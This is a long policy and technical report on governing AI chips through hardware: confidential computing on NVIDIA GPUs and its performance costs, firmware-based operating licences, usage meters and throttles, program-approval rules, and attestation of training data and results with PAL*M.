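Devices normally read memory directly, without involving the processor. A GPU cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory this way, so it uses the staging buffer instead. Anyone on the server can read the buffer, so its contents must be encrypted or at least signed. The GPU and the driver also keep a counter for each channel and use it in the encryption. If the operator puts an old message back into the buffer, the counter no longer matches and the message fails its check.

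Data inside the GPU's protected region are unencrypted, but a firewall stops software on the server from reading them. Gu and colleagues found this, and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) gives the same account, though *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the data as encrypted. The firewall would not stop someone who opened the GPU's package and probed the memory inside. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks, and Gu and colleagues consider them difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

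To test the firewall, researchers read the GPU's entire 16-megabyte register space, as an attacker on the server could. In ordinary mode, 7.94 per cent of the roughly four million reads returned data. In confidential mode, almost all returned zero, but 1,042 still returned data. NVIDIA has not documented those registers, so nobody outside the company can say with confidence whether they matter.

The team also found information leaking through the staging buffers. NVIDIA encrypts the content of the commands exchanged with the GPU's main control processor but leaves the queue information around them readable. An attacker could follow the traffic and possibly reorder, repeat or drop commands. The signals that report the end of a memory wipe are also unprotected. None of these weaknesses directly exposed the customer's data, and the team reported them to NVIDIA. The team could say least about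 the path through NVIDIA's CUDA software, which carries most of a real workload, because its code is closed.

### From one GPU to a rack

A large model does not fit on one GPU, so it has to be split across several, which constantly exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. This traffic leaves the chip, as PCIe traffic does, so each GPU generation has had to deal with it.

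Hopper at first supported only one confidential GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all of a server's GPUs to one tenant. It became generally available for eight-GPU Hopper servers with CUDA 12.8. The mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not between GPUs, a choice Gu and colleagues attribute to performance. It treats NVLink, the network connecting the GPUs, as private because no other tenant is using it. A customer who needs two GPUs must therefore take all eight or do without NVLink.

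Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, so tenants can share the network. The operator divides a server's GPUs into partitions of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang tested this on a server with eight B300s, a Blackwell model, in what they believe were the first public measurements of the feature. Two tenants with two GPUs each ran side by side, and each could see only its own pair. Data moved within a pair at 510 gigabytes per second, and setting up a partition took 10 to 20 seconds. Software faults prevented Yin and Wang from running a workload across four or eight GPUs, although NVIDIA documents both sizes as supported.

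NVIDIA claims that its rack-scale platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, is a single security domain that includes the connections between the chips. Encryption has to keep up with heavy traffic on those connections, as VentureBeat gives the rack's total NVLink bandwidth as 260 terabytes per second, twice that of the comparable Blackwell rack. The claim rests on NVIDIA's own description and has not had the kind of outside testing that Hopper and Blackwell have had.

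| Generation | What one tenant receives | Traffic between GPUs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | One GPU | None | Tests by Gu and colleagues |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | All the GPUs in a server | Not encrypted | NVIDIA's documentation |
| Blackwell | 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs on a shared network | Encrypted | Tests by Yin and Wang, with a workload on 2 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Up to a rack of 72 GPUs | Inside the protected domain, according to NVIDIA | NVIDIA's claim |

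### The part of the network that a tenant cannot check

Sharing the network created a new gap in the attestation evidence. The server's operator runs a program called the Fabric Manager outside any tenant's virtual machine. This program divides the GPUs into partitions and sets the routing tables of the switches between them.

Yin and Wang list what a tenant on a B300 server can verify: the TDX evidence for its own virtual machine, each GPU's attestation report, whether confidential mode is on, and the state and layout of the network as seen from inside. The tenant cannot verify which Fabric Manager program set up its partition, how the operator configured that program, or where the switches will send its traffic. It has to trust the operator on these points, although confidential computing was meant to remove that need.

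Encryption should limit the damage, since a misrouted message is of little use to someone without the key. But a tenant with several GPUs still has weaker evidence in this respect than a tenant with one, who does not depend on the Fabric Manager at all. Yin and Wang suggest moving the Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can itself be attested and having it sign the routing tables.

The gap matters more for export control than for privacy. To check a limit on cluster size remotely, such as the one in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 example, an inspector would need evidence of which chips can communicate with which others. The chips' attestation reports would not provide it, because each report covers one chip's firmware and settings. If the operator can reconfigure the network in software without the change appearing in the evidence, one large cluster could look like many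 small ones.

### Direct connections between processor and GPU

Staging buffers are a workaround for a hardware limitation: the processor blocks all devices from a confidential virtual machine's memory because it cannot distinguish a trustworthy device from a malicious one. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) provides a way to distinguish them. Intel's implementation is called TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

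In the sequence Gu and colleagues describe, the operator assigns a GPU to a virtual machine, and a trusted component on the processor's side then contacts one inside the GPU. The processor-side component authenticates the GPU, checks its firmware measurements and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision. If the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the GPU may read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. Hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe traffic using a companion standard called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). Intel marks trusted traffic with a dedicated bit in each packet, and AMD's processors keep a table of every device's security attributes.

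Programmers would no longer have to decide which data to encrypt for the staging buffer, so they would have fewer chances to leave something out. Transfers would also be faster, because the processor currently encrypts the data in software.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the direct connection requires the processor and the GPU to support TDISP and IDE, and any PCIe switch between them to let the encrypted traffic through. The white paper presents this connection as one of two ways to bring a GPU into a protected environment, which could give the impression that customers can already choose it.

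In practice, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs could not yet avoid staging buffers, at least in the first half of 2026. Gu and colleagues cite the release notes of NVIDIA's driver version 590, under which both still used only these buffers. Linux first supported PCIe encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more support to follow in later versions. Asad and Grunseid tested a newer kernel and driver and still describe TDISP as not yet shipping on that combination.

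TDISP follows the usual direction of attestation, in which the hardware proves itself to the user. A GPU that had to establish whose virtual machine it was serving would need a further check, which the protocol as described does not include.

### What confidential mode costs

If a law required owners to run accelerators in confidential mode, they would have to accept any resulting loss of speed. Four groups published measurements on Blackwell GPUs in 2026, all with Intel TDX on the CPU. Their results range from almost no slowdown to more than double the normal delay, though most of this variation can be explained.

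Confidential computing barely slows arithmetic inside the GPU. Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300 and measured 99.8 per cent of normal speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications, which the GPU ran without involving the processor, took about 0.1 per cent longer than usual.

Transfers from the processor to the GPU, however, fell from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second, about 20% of normal, when a program used a single CUDA context (one session between a program and the GPU). Opening several transfer queues within that session did not help, because the GPU handled their encrypted transfers one after another. Running several processes at once raised the speed to between 60% and 70% of normal. Transfers slowed to much the same level on an H200, a Hopper GPU, so the problem is not specific to Blackwell.

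Serving a model (answering users' requests with it) requires many small transfers. In Yin and Wang's tests, confidential mode reduced serving throughput, the number of tokens (word fragments) that the GPU produces per second, by 13 to 27 per cent. They traced nearly all of the loss in one case to 1,138 small copy operations, each about 44 times slower than normal. The serving software, vLLM, issues these copies in the background so that other work can continue, but in confidential mode they block that work. Turning off this optimisation recovered 57 per cent of the lost throughput. When requests arrived at a low, fixed rate, the loss was 1.1 per cent, because the connection was idle most of the time.

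These results call for some caution because Yin and Wang work at Phala, which builds confidential-computing products, and most of their B300 figures come from single runs on borrowed hardware that they have since returned. They say the figures can show large effects but not small differences. The general mechanism looks solid, since other groups found it independently, but the exact percentages may not hold for another server.

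Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, ran a more tightly controlled comparison on one server with eight B200s. They ran each workload twice from the same disks, changing only the GPU's confidential mode and the virtual machine's TDX protection. They restarted the server between runs, after an early test without a restart had shown a 16 per cent loss on a workload that really loses about 2 per cent. They repeated each measurement five times for their main serving result.

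With well-tuned software, confidential computing reduced performance when serving a large model by about 3 per cent on eight GPUs and 1.5 per cent on four. With the standard version of SGLang, another serving program, a small model on one GPU lost 34 to 39 per cent of its performance. With a patched version, the loss on one GPU was 1 per cent or less at most load levels, but that test used a different and much larger model, so the two results are not a strict before-and-after comparison.

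The paper attributes the slowdown to two sources. Each command from the processor to the GPU takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, though good software avoids much of this delay by recording a long sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single instruction. Encrypting traffic between GPUs adds further overhead, which software can reduce only by sending less data. Bandwidth for direct copies between GPUs fell by 11 to 18 per cent. For one common collective operation, in which all GPUs combine their results, the paper reports a loss of about 10 per cent, but its figures of 185 and 156 gigabytes per second imply a loss of nearly 16 per cent.

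Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, complicate the second part of this explanation. The extra delay they measured per exchange between GPUs was similar on Hopper, which does not encrypt NVLink, and on Blackwell, which does. For small messages, most of the delay may therefore come from setting up each exchange in confidential mode rather than from encryption. For serving, they measured extra delay per token ranging from about 1 per cent with tuned software to over 100 per cent with untuned software and few simultaneous users. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells private access to AI models on this hardware.

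In its own test on B300s with a patched SGLang, NVIDIA measured throughput losses between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent, depending on the number and length of requests. Its headline figure of 98 per cent of normal performance is near the favourable end of that range.

| Measured by | GPUs | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Serving, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Serving, tuned software | About 1–3% |
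| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Serving a small model, standard software | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Serving, mostly default settings | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | About 10–13% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200 | Fine-tuning on eight GPUs | 18–32% |

For serving, the performance loss depends mainly on software, and operators with competent engineers can probably keep it to a few per cent. Training matters more for export controls, but there is less evidence about it and the reported losses are larger. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13 per cent with 16-bit numbers and 24 per cent with a faster 8-bit format. Verma and Drean, who ran each configuration once, lost 18 to 21 per cent when they adjusted all of a model's weights and around 30 per cent when they trained only a small set of added weights. The groups used different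 models and training software, which may account for much of the disagreement. Neither tested more than eight GPUs, whereas developers train the largest models on many thousands, spread across many servers. Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, as they usually do, so traffic between servers has to take a slower route through the processors.

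### Accelerators from other makers

A comparable product from another maker would need a device key that the maker certifies, a signed report on the accelerator's firmware, protected memory, and encrypted connections to the processor and to other accelerators. AMD makes both EPYC processors and Instinct GPUs, and Intel also sells both kinds of chip, but SEV-TIO and TDX Connect are processor features. An accelerator must also implement its own side of TDISP.

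In the table, "unconfirmed" means that support is an open question, not that the chip lacks it.

| Accelerator | Confidential mode on the accelerator itself | Note |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Yes | Commercial product, with independent tests |
| NVIDIA Rubin | Yes, according to NVIDIA | Rack-scale protection claimed |
| AMD Instinct | Unconfirmed | SEV-TIO is a feature of AMD's processors |
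| Intel's AI accelerators | Unconfirmed | TDX Connect is a feature of Intel's processors |
| Google TPU | Unconfirmed | |
| AWS Trainium | Unconfirmed | |
| Huawei Ascend | Unconfirmed as a product | Research design, Ascend-CC |
| Graphcore IPU | Research design, ITX | |

NVIDIA's confidential mode needs a virtual machine under TDX or SEV-SNP. ITX and Ascend-CC, two research designs, require no TEE in the server's processor, a difference that matters for authorisation. The owner of the data encrypts them before they reach the server, and only the accelerator can decrypt them, so the processor passes them along without being able to read them. Gu and colleagues observe that researchers working on chips like those in ITX and Ascend-CC have generally had more freedom to change the hardware than those working on NVIDIA's GPUs.

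If an accelerator had to verify that its user was authorised, doing so entirely on the accelerator would likewise avoid relying on the server's processor and software. The server's owner chooses both, and could pair the accelerator with an old processor that has known flaws.

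## How could signed licences limit who may use an accelerator?

An accelerator could check an operating licence in its own firmware, without relying on the server's processor or software. Such schemes are usually called offline licensing, because the accelerator can check a licence without a network connection. CNAS and RAND outlined the idea in January 2024 but did not settle the details. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the details of the simplest version Petrie could devise. A chipmaker might deliver this version as a firmware update, even to accelerators it had already sold.

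### Petrie's firmware design

A licence in this design is a file containing the ID of one device, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's circuits). The regulator signs the file with its private key. The matching public key is part of the accelerator's firmware, so the owner cannot replace that key without invalidating the manufacturer's signature on the firmware.

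After secure boot, the accelerator goes through these steps.

1. It looks in its permanent memory for a stored licence.
2. It compares the device ID in the licence with its own. Without this check, one licence would work on thousands of chips.
3. It checks that the licence number is higher than any it has already used.
4. It checks that the allowance is reasonable, for example that it is not negative.
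5. It verifies the signature with the regulator's public key.
6. If no stored licence passes, it reports an error, asks for more licences and refuses to compute.
7. If a licence passes, it records the licence number as used and then adds the allowance to its meter.
8. It counts the meter down as it runs. At zero it halts and returns to step 1.

If the owner cuts the power between the two actions in step 7, he loses a licence. If the actions happened in the opposite order, he might be able to use the same licence again.

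The record of used licences must be kept in memory that the owner cannot return to an earlier state. An owner who can write to ordinary flash memory could save a copy of the record, use a licence, then restore the copy and use the licence again. Signing the record would not prevent this, because the old copy would also have a valid signature. Petrie suggests eFuses, which cannot be reset once burned. Accelerators with rollback protection already have this kind of memory for their firmware version, but Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits remain free. NVIDIA's public documentation implies that the H100 has such memory but does not give the unused amount.

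Petrie roughly estimated that a chipmaker could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. He thought this would probably be simpler than building the cryptocurrency mining limits that NVIDIA added to some products in 2021, since the firmware would not have to distinguish between kinds of job. Two years later, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still classed hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

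### How long a licence lasts

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An accelerator running at an assumed 1.7 gigahertz completes 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the licence lasts

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

An accelerator in continuous use needs about 53.6 licences a year, so a data centre with 10,000 accelerators needs about 536,000, or roughly one a minute. A computer can easily sign licences at that rate. Keeping the list of devices accurate and getting each licence to the right chip on time are harder, and a late licence leaves an approved owner with an idle machine.

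The permanent memory imposes a stricter limit. If each licence lasts 6.8 days and uses up one of 100 spare bits, the chip runs out of bits after about 680 days. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, assumes that an accelerator stays in service for around three years, so the bits would run out well before the chip was due to be retired.

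A regulator can save bits by making each licence last longer, but if it decides to withdraw permission, it must then wait longer for the licence to expire. The figures below assume the same clock speed, continuous use and 100 spare bits.

| Duration of one licence | Clock cycles | Licences a year for 10,000 chips | Time until the bits run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 3,650,000 | 100 days |
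| 6.8 days | 10¹⁵ | 536,000 | 681 days |
| 11 days | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 332,000 | 3 years |
| 30 days | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 122,000 | 8 years |
| 90 days | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 41,000 | 25 years |

With these assumptions, licences lasting about 11 days each would just cover three years. Daily licences would allow the fastest withdrawal but would use up the chip's capacity for licences in little more than three months.

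Restarts make the problem worse because, in Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current allowance and needs a new licence when it starts again. An owner who switches an accelerator off every evening would therefore burn 100 of its bits in 100 days, even with 90-day licences. Keeping the allowance through a power cut would require memory that only the chip can rewrite.

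The allowance also does not expire on a fixed date. At half the clock speed, the example licence would last 13.6 days instead of 6.8, and an unused licence stays valid indefinitely. An owner could therefore stockpile licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that, before issuing new licences, the regulator demand an attestation report showing that the chip has used its old ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a real-time clock on the chip, which would let a licence expire on a fixed date, but the owner must not be able to slow that clock by changing its temperature or power supply.

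### Licences, meters and throttles

The RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues divides a licensing scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence specifies how much work a chip may do, the meter counts the work, and the throttle restricts the chip once the allowance runs out. Petrie's design counts clock cycles and halts the chip completely, but a design could use a different meter or throttle. O'Gara and colleagues reproduce RAND's list of what a chip could count and the kind of work each count indicates.

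| What the meter counts | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Uses of the floating-point arithmetic units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Uses of the integer arithmetic units | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Handling of weights, intermediate results and batches of training data |
| Data moved between accelerators, for example over NVLink | Training or serving a model across several chips |
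| Data moved over PCIe | Saving copies of a model, distributed training, loading of training data |
| Energy | How heavily the hardware is used |
| Clock cycles | How heavily the hardware is used |

Clock cycles and energy reveal little about the type of job, so a weather simulation could use up a licence as fast as a training run. Petrie accepts this because his licence is only meant to switch a chip on or off. He prefers clock cycles because every AI chip can count them, their count closely tracks ordinary running time, and a chip probably has several clocks and can compare their readings to detect tampering.

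Counting arithmetic would match existing law better. The EU's AI Act, for instance, sets its threshold for the most capable general-purpose models at 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training. But if a meter counted only floating-point operations, an owner could move some work to the integer units. A meter on the traffic between accelerators would mainly affect jobs that run on many chips, which might suit a regulator worried only about large training runs. Using several meters together would close some of these gaps and make tampering harder. If their readings disagreed, the chip could cancel the rest of its allowance.

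Much of the counting hardware already exists. Ansari, citing RAND's analysis, reports that the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. A licensing scheme would need extra logic to compare their readings with the licensed maximum. Engineers built these counters for debugging and measuring performance, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset them. Ansari considers adapted counters the cheapest kind of meter and the weakest against a hostile owner, and recommends them for domestic rules under which cloud providers cooperate.

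An accelerator could slow down when its licence expires instead of stopping completely. RAND describes a version in which a GPU falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance, and compares it with Intel On Demand, which locked processor functions until the customer paid. The owner could still test the slowed hardware and install a new licence. However, a smuggler with enough chips would keep some useful computing power, because 10,000 accelerators running at 1 per cent could do about as much work as 100 licensed ones. A throttle could also restrict a single function, such as memory transfers. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises existing proposals for only turning chips on or off, and argues for hardware that can adjust a chip's performance continuously.

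### Linking a licence to a person or firm

Petrie's licence identifies a chip but not its user. The regulator assesses the owner before signing the licence. In the simplest version, the owner emails the regulator a list of device IDs. The regulator may ask who the owner is, where the chips are and what the owner will use them for, but the answers are not passed to the accelerator.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, considers this separation useful because a regulator can refuse to renew a licence over conduct the chip could not have detected. The paper also suggests requiring a signature for a particular training run. This would narrow what a licensed chip may do, but the chip would still not identify who had submitted the run.

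The most direct way to check the user is to require each job to come with a party certificate and a signature made with the matching private key. The licence could list the approved parties' public keys. Petrie's design includes neither the list nor the signature check, so a chipmaker would have to add both.

Alternatively, the regulator could issue licences only to owners it has vetted, as Petrie proposes. The chip needs no new functions for this, but the regulator needs an accurate record of who owns which chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a registry that links each chip's public key to an ownership record. CNAS says inspections would be needed in some cases to check the chips for tampering.

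For rented accelerators, the cloud provider could hold the licences and vouch for its tenants. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, and Ansari describes a similar duty for cloud providers that covers a customer's identity, ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose. The accelerator would check only the provider's licence, and the provider's own login system would control which tenants could use it.

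The three arrangements fail in different situations.

| Situation | Party certificate with each job | Licence for a vetted owner | Provider vouches for tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner sells the chip to an unapproved buyer | The chip rejects the buyer, unless the seller shares its key | The chip runs until its stored licences are used up | The provider's checks no longer apply, so only the chip's licence limits the buyer |
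| An approved party runs jobs for somebody else | The chip accepts the jobs | The chip accepts the jobs | The provider sees its tenant but not the tenant's client |
| A thief steals credentials | The thief can submit jobs until the key expires or the chip learns of the theft | A copied licence is useless on other chips | The thief can use the tenant's account until the provider blocks it |
| A prohibited party rents the chip remotely | The chip rejects the renter if it requires the renter's own certificate | The chip accepts the renter | The provider can refuse, but the renter can try another provider |

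#### Resale and theft

A licence for a vetted owner works fairly well against hardware theft. A thief who took an accelerator with five unused licences of the example size could run it for about 34 days before needing a renewal. Resale is harder to stop because the seller can keep applying for renewals as though he still owned the chip, and the regulator's paperwork will look normal. Petrie therefore suggests carrying out unannounced inspections and refusing further licences for any chips found to be missing.

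A party certificate would immediately stop an unapproved buyer from using the accelerator, provided the seller kept the private key secret. If someone stole the key, the regulator could revoke it, but an accelerator without a network connection would keep accepting it until someone delivered the revocation, perhaps with the next licence. Short-lived certificates would reduce the damage but would need renewing more often.

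#### Subletting and remote rental

None of the arrangements handles subletting well, because an approved firm can use its own key to sign for another firm's job. The regulator would have to find out about it from contracts, payments or an informant.

The main weakness of licensing owners is that a prohibited company can rent the chip over the internet while it stays in the approved data centre and the approved owner renews its licences honestly. A cloud provider is much better placed to notice this, since it knows who pays the bill. But Ansari notes that a customer rejected by one provider can divide its work among several others or move to another jurisdiction. One proposal Ansari cites would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Unless providers shared their totals, a customer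 could stay below the warning level at each of them.

#### Front companies

All three arrangements depend on vetting, which a front company might pass by deception. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that the Chinese technology company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

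Operating licences would nevertheless improve on export licences by giving a regulator some control over chips after they have shipped. If the regulator later discovered that a licence holder was a front company, it could refuse the next renewal. In the worked example, the company's chips would then stop working within about a week, or later if the company held licences in reserve.

A regulator could combine the arrangements by licensing the owner, requiring a certificate from each user and making cloud providers check their tenants. Together these measures would cover ordinary resale, stolen hardware and open rental to a prohibited party, but an approved firm that knowingly worked for such a party would still pass the checks.

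### Storing licences or requesting approval at each start

Petrie's main design lets an owner load several licences in advance. In his alternative for chips without suitable permanent memory, the chip generates a request containing a random number each time it starts, and the owner forwards the request to the regulator. If the chip is already on the approved list, the regulator's computer can sign the request immediately. The chip checks that the signed reply contains its random number, runs for a fixed number of operations and then must generate a new request.

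The random number replaces the record of used licences, so the chip does not have to burn a fuse. Petrie's later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design that builds the licence checks into the chip's circuits. It uses 128-bit random numbers and resets the allowance to zero whenever the chip powers on. The paper estimates the chance of a new number matching a previously approved one at about 1 in 10²⁵. It also describes a variant with a permanent counter, where 2,000 one-time bits per security block would be enough for daily licences over five years. The shortage of one-time bits is therefore a problem for existing accelerators more than for future ones.

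| | Licences stored in advance | Approval requested at each start |
|---|---|---|
| Data that must leave the site | Device IDs, and possibly proof that the chip has used its old licences | A new random number for every request |
| Permanent memory | One bit for each licence | None for recording licences |
| If the network fails while the chip is running | It finishes its allowance and loads the next stored licence | It finishes its allowance and then stops |
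| If the chip restarts while the network is down | It loads the next stored licence | It waits for approval by another route |
| Longest delay after the regulator withdraws permission, with 10¹⁵ cycles per licence | 6.8 days for every licence the chip holds | 6.8 days |

Stored licences suit air-gapped sites, which keep their computers disconnected from outside networks for security. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes delivering licences to these sites on physical media and having staff renew them periodically by hand. The sites would have to send out almost nothing except the device IDs, unless the regulator also wants proof of use.

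Requesting approval is more awkward for these sites because they must send data out every time. In the embedded design, the security blocks' random numbers total about 10 kilobytes, and the paper acknowledges that operators may worry about secrets leaving by the same route. That is too little data to hold a large model's weights but more than enough for a password or an encryption key.

In both arrangements, the regulator makes decisions only occasionally, while the chip counts use continuously. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents already in use, divides the work the same way and adds a fixed limit in the accelerator that no licence can exceed. This limit would contain the damage from an excessive allowance signed by mistake, but only if it applied to the chip's total use and not just to each licence.

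Network failures are a more common problem than withdrawn permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore the connection, and emergency delivery by satellite link or hand-carried storage device. These measures work as long as the accelerators keep running. A power cut that also takes down the network causes more trouble if the site requests approval at each start, because every chip loses its allowance at once and needs a new approval before it can compute. Staff could carry the chips' random numbers out and the signed approvals back in, but if the power failed again in the meantime, the chips would generate new numbers and the approvals would be useless.

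## How could updatable firmware limit which programs may run?

An accelerator with a valid operating licence runs whatever its user submits. A regulator might want finer control, for example to let a data centre run existing models but not train very large new ones. The accelerator would then also have to enforce a policy of signed rules on which parties and programs it accepts. AI software changes constantly, so the authorising body would need to change the policy on chips already in use, which it could do through firmware updates.

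### Three kinds of rule

Under the simplest rule, the firmware hashes a program before it starts and checks whether the hash, called a measurement, is on a list signed by the authorising body. Alternatively, the firmware could accept any program signed by an approved developer. A property rule limits what a program does, regardless of which program it is, for instance by capping a training run at 10²⁶ operations.

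| Situation | List of measurements | Approved developer's signature | Compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer changes one line of code | Rejects the program until the list is updated | Accepts it once the developer signs the new version | Accepts it, if the run stays below the limit |
| Software compiles new GPU code at launch | Rejects the code, unless the rule covers only the compiler | Rejects the code, unless the compiler can sign it | Accepts the code and counts its operations |
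| A general framework runs an unknown model | Accepts any model once the framework is listed | Accepts any model once the framework is signed | Applies the same limit to every model |
| A permitted program receives forbidden data | Accepts the job | Accepts the job | Accepts the job, if it stays below the limit |

A list of hashes suits a finished service that rarely changes, but it would be impractical for research, because developers edit their code many times a day and each edit changes the hash. Signatures remove the delay of approving each new hash, but the authorising body then relies on the developer's judgement. An approved developer could sign a prohibited training program, and so could anyone who stole the developer's signing key.

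GPU code also may not exist in its final form when the authorising body writes its list. Developers compile GPU programs, called kernels (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), into an intermediate form, which other software translates into the GPU's own instructions either in advance or at launch (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, *WarpGuard*, 2026). The body could instead approve the compiler that translates the code at launch, but that compiler runs on a server that the owner controls.

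Approving a general framework such as PyTorch, which developers use to build and train models, amounts to approving every model written in it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests allowing programs to reach the hardware only through a restricted framework. This framework could leave out functions that forbidden jobs need, or require developers to declare a model's size and number of layers. Developers would have to adapt their work to it. Using a modified PyTorch would save effort, but its code was not designed as a security barrier and might have exploitable flaws.

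### What an accelerator can observe

The server's main processor (the host) chooses which kernels run, in what order and on which data. The accelerator receives the resulting arithmetic and memory traffic. Petrie and Aarne note that each chip in a large job, viewed alone, may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication. Training a model and answering questions with it both consist largely of matrix multiplication.

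Even a list of approved kernels does not show whether the host launched the right one. Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, give the example of an attacker who replaces a robot's obstacle-detection model with another legitimate model that usually reports no obstacle. Both models' kernels would pass a hash check, and NVIDIA's GPU software does not check that the kernel it launches is the intended one.

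WarpGuard, a system by Lindenmeier and colleagues, assigns each launch point in the host program a list of permitted kernels and launch settings. It records every launch, traces the path each kernel takes through its code, and sends the records to a verifier. They built a prototype on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer with 8 gigabytes of memory.

WarpGuard would need a more secure base to work against an accelerator's owner, because it trusts the operating system, the GPU drivers and NVIDIA's CUDA software, which the owner normally controls. It also excludes code generated while a program runs and relies on other defences to prevent code injection. NVIDIA's GPUs can execute code from memory that programs can write to, so a flaw in an approved kernel could let an attacker run code that isn't on the approved list.

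A complete record of the computation would still not reveal its purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a model searching a computer system for vulnerabilities. The computation can be identical whether the user plans to repair the vulnerabilities or exploit them.

### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021 NVIDIA tried to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card, because miners were buying cards that it wanted to sell to gamers. It designed the card's driver to detect attributes of the algorithm used to mine Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. NVIDIA said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware protected the limit.

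NVIDIA launched the limit on mining speed in February 2021. In March, it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. NVIDIA later limited other cards too, but mining software gradually recovered some of the lost speed. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored all of it. The limit therefore slowed miners for a little over a year, with gaps.

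Mining was a fairly easy target, since every Ethereum miner had to run the same repetitive algorithm to get a valid result. AI developers can change a model's structure, number format and kernels and still get a useful model. However, a regulator could inspect data centres, whereas NVIDIA had little control over cards in private homes.

Petrie and Aarne expect similar trouble with software that classifies AI jobs from power use, memory traffic and communication patterns. Someone willing to break the rules openly could keep modifying a forbidden job until the classifier accepted it. The changes would probably make the job less efficient, but they might accept that. False alarms are also a problem, because an honest developer might have to reveal confidential work to clear one. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping old usage logs and rechecking them with improved classifiers, which could deter only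 firms that still fear being caught later.

### Attesting to data and results with PAL\*M

A verifier can require the developer to run a job in software that records its inputs and outputs, rather than guessing what the job is from its behaviour. PAL\*M, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, does this inside a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, with an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode.

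For a training run, PAL\*M hashes the data set, the model's architecture, the training settings, the tokenizer (which splits text into word fragments) and the finished model. It puts these hashes, the name of the operation and the verifier's challenge into the TDX report, along with the GPU's attestation evidence. It can produce similar evidence for fine-tuning, evaluation and conversations with a model. The verifier learns which inputs produced which output without seeing confidential data or model weights.

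Large data sets are difficult to measure because they do not fit in protected memory. They stay on a disk that the server's operator controls, and training software reads their records in random order. If PAL\*M hashed the whole file beforehand, the operator could change a record before the software read it. If it hashed the records one after another as they arrived, the result would depend on their order.

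PAL\*M therefore uses a multiset hash, which does not depend on order. Each record *b* is hashed to a number *h(b)*, and the numbers are multiplied together:

MSH(*M*) = ∏ *h(b)*^*n(b)*

Here *M* is the collection of records read and *n(b)* is the number of times record *b* was read. The multiplication is in a finite field with a 2,048-bit prime, so the result keeps a fixed size. PAL\*M adds each record's index to the record before hashing, which exposes an operator who answers a request with the wrong record.

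The extra time depends heavily on the task. The baseline below is the same job on the same confidential hardware without PAL\*M. For tasks that used a data set from disk, the figures include the time spent on the multiset hash.

| Task | Baseline | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, a small language model | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1% |
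| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on the MMLU benchmark | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| A 50-prompt conversation with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
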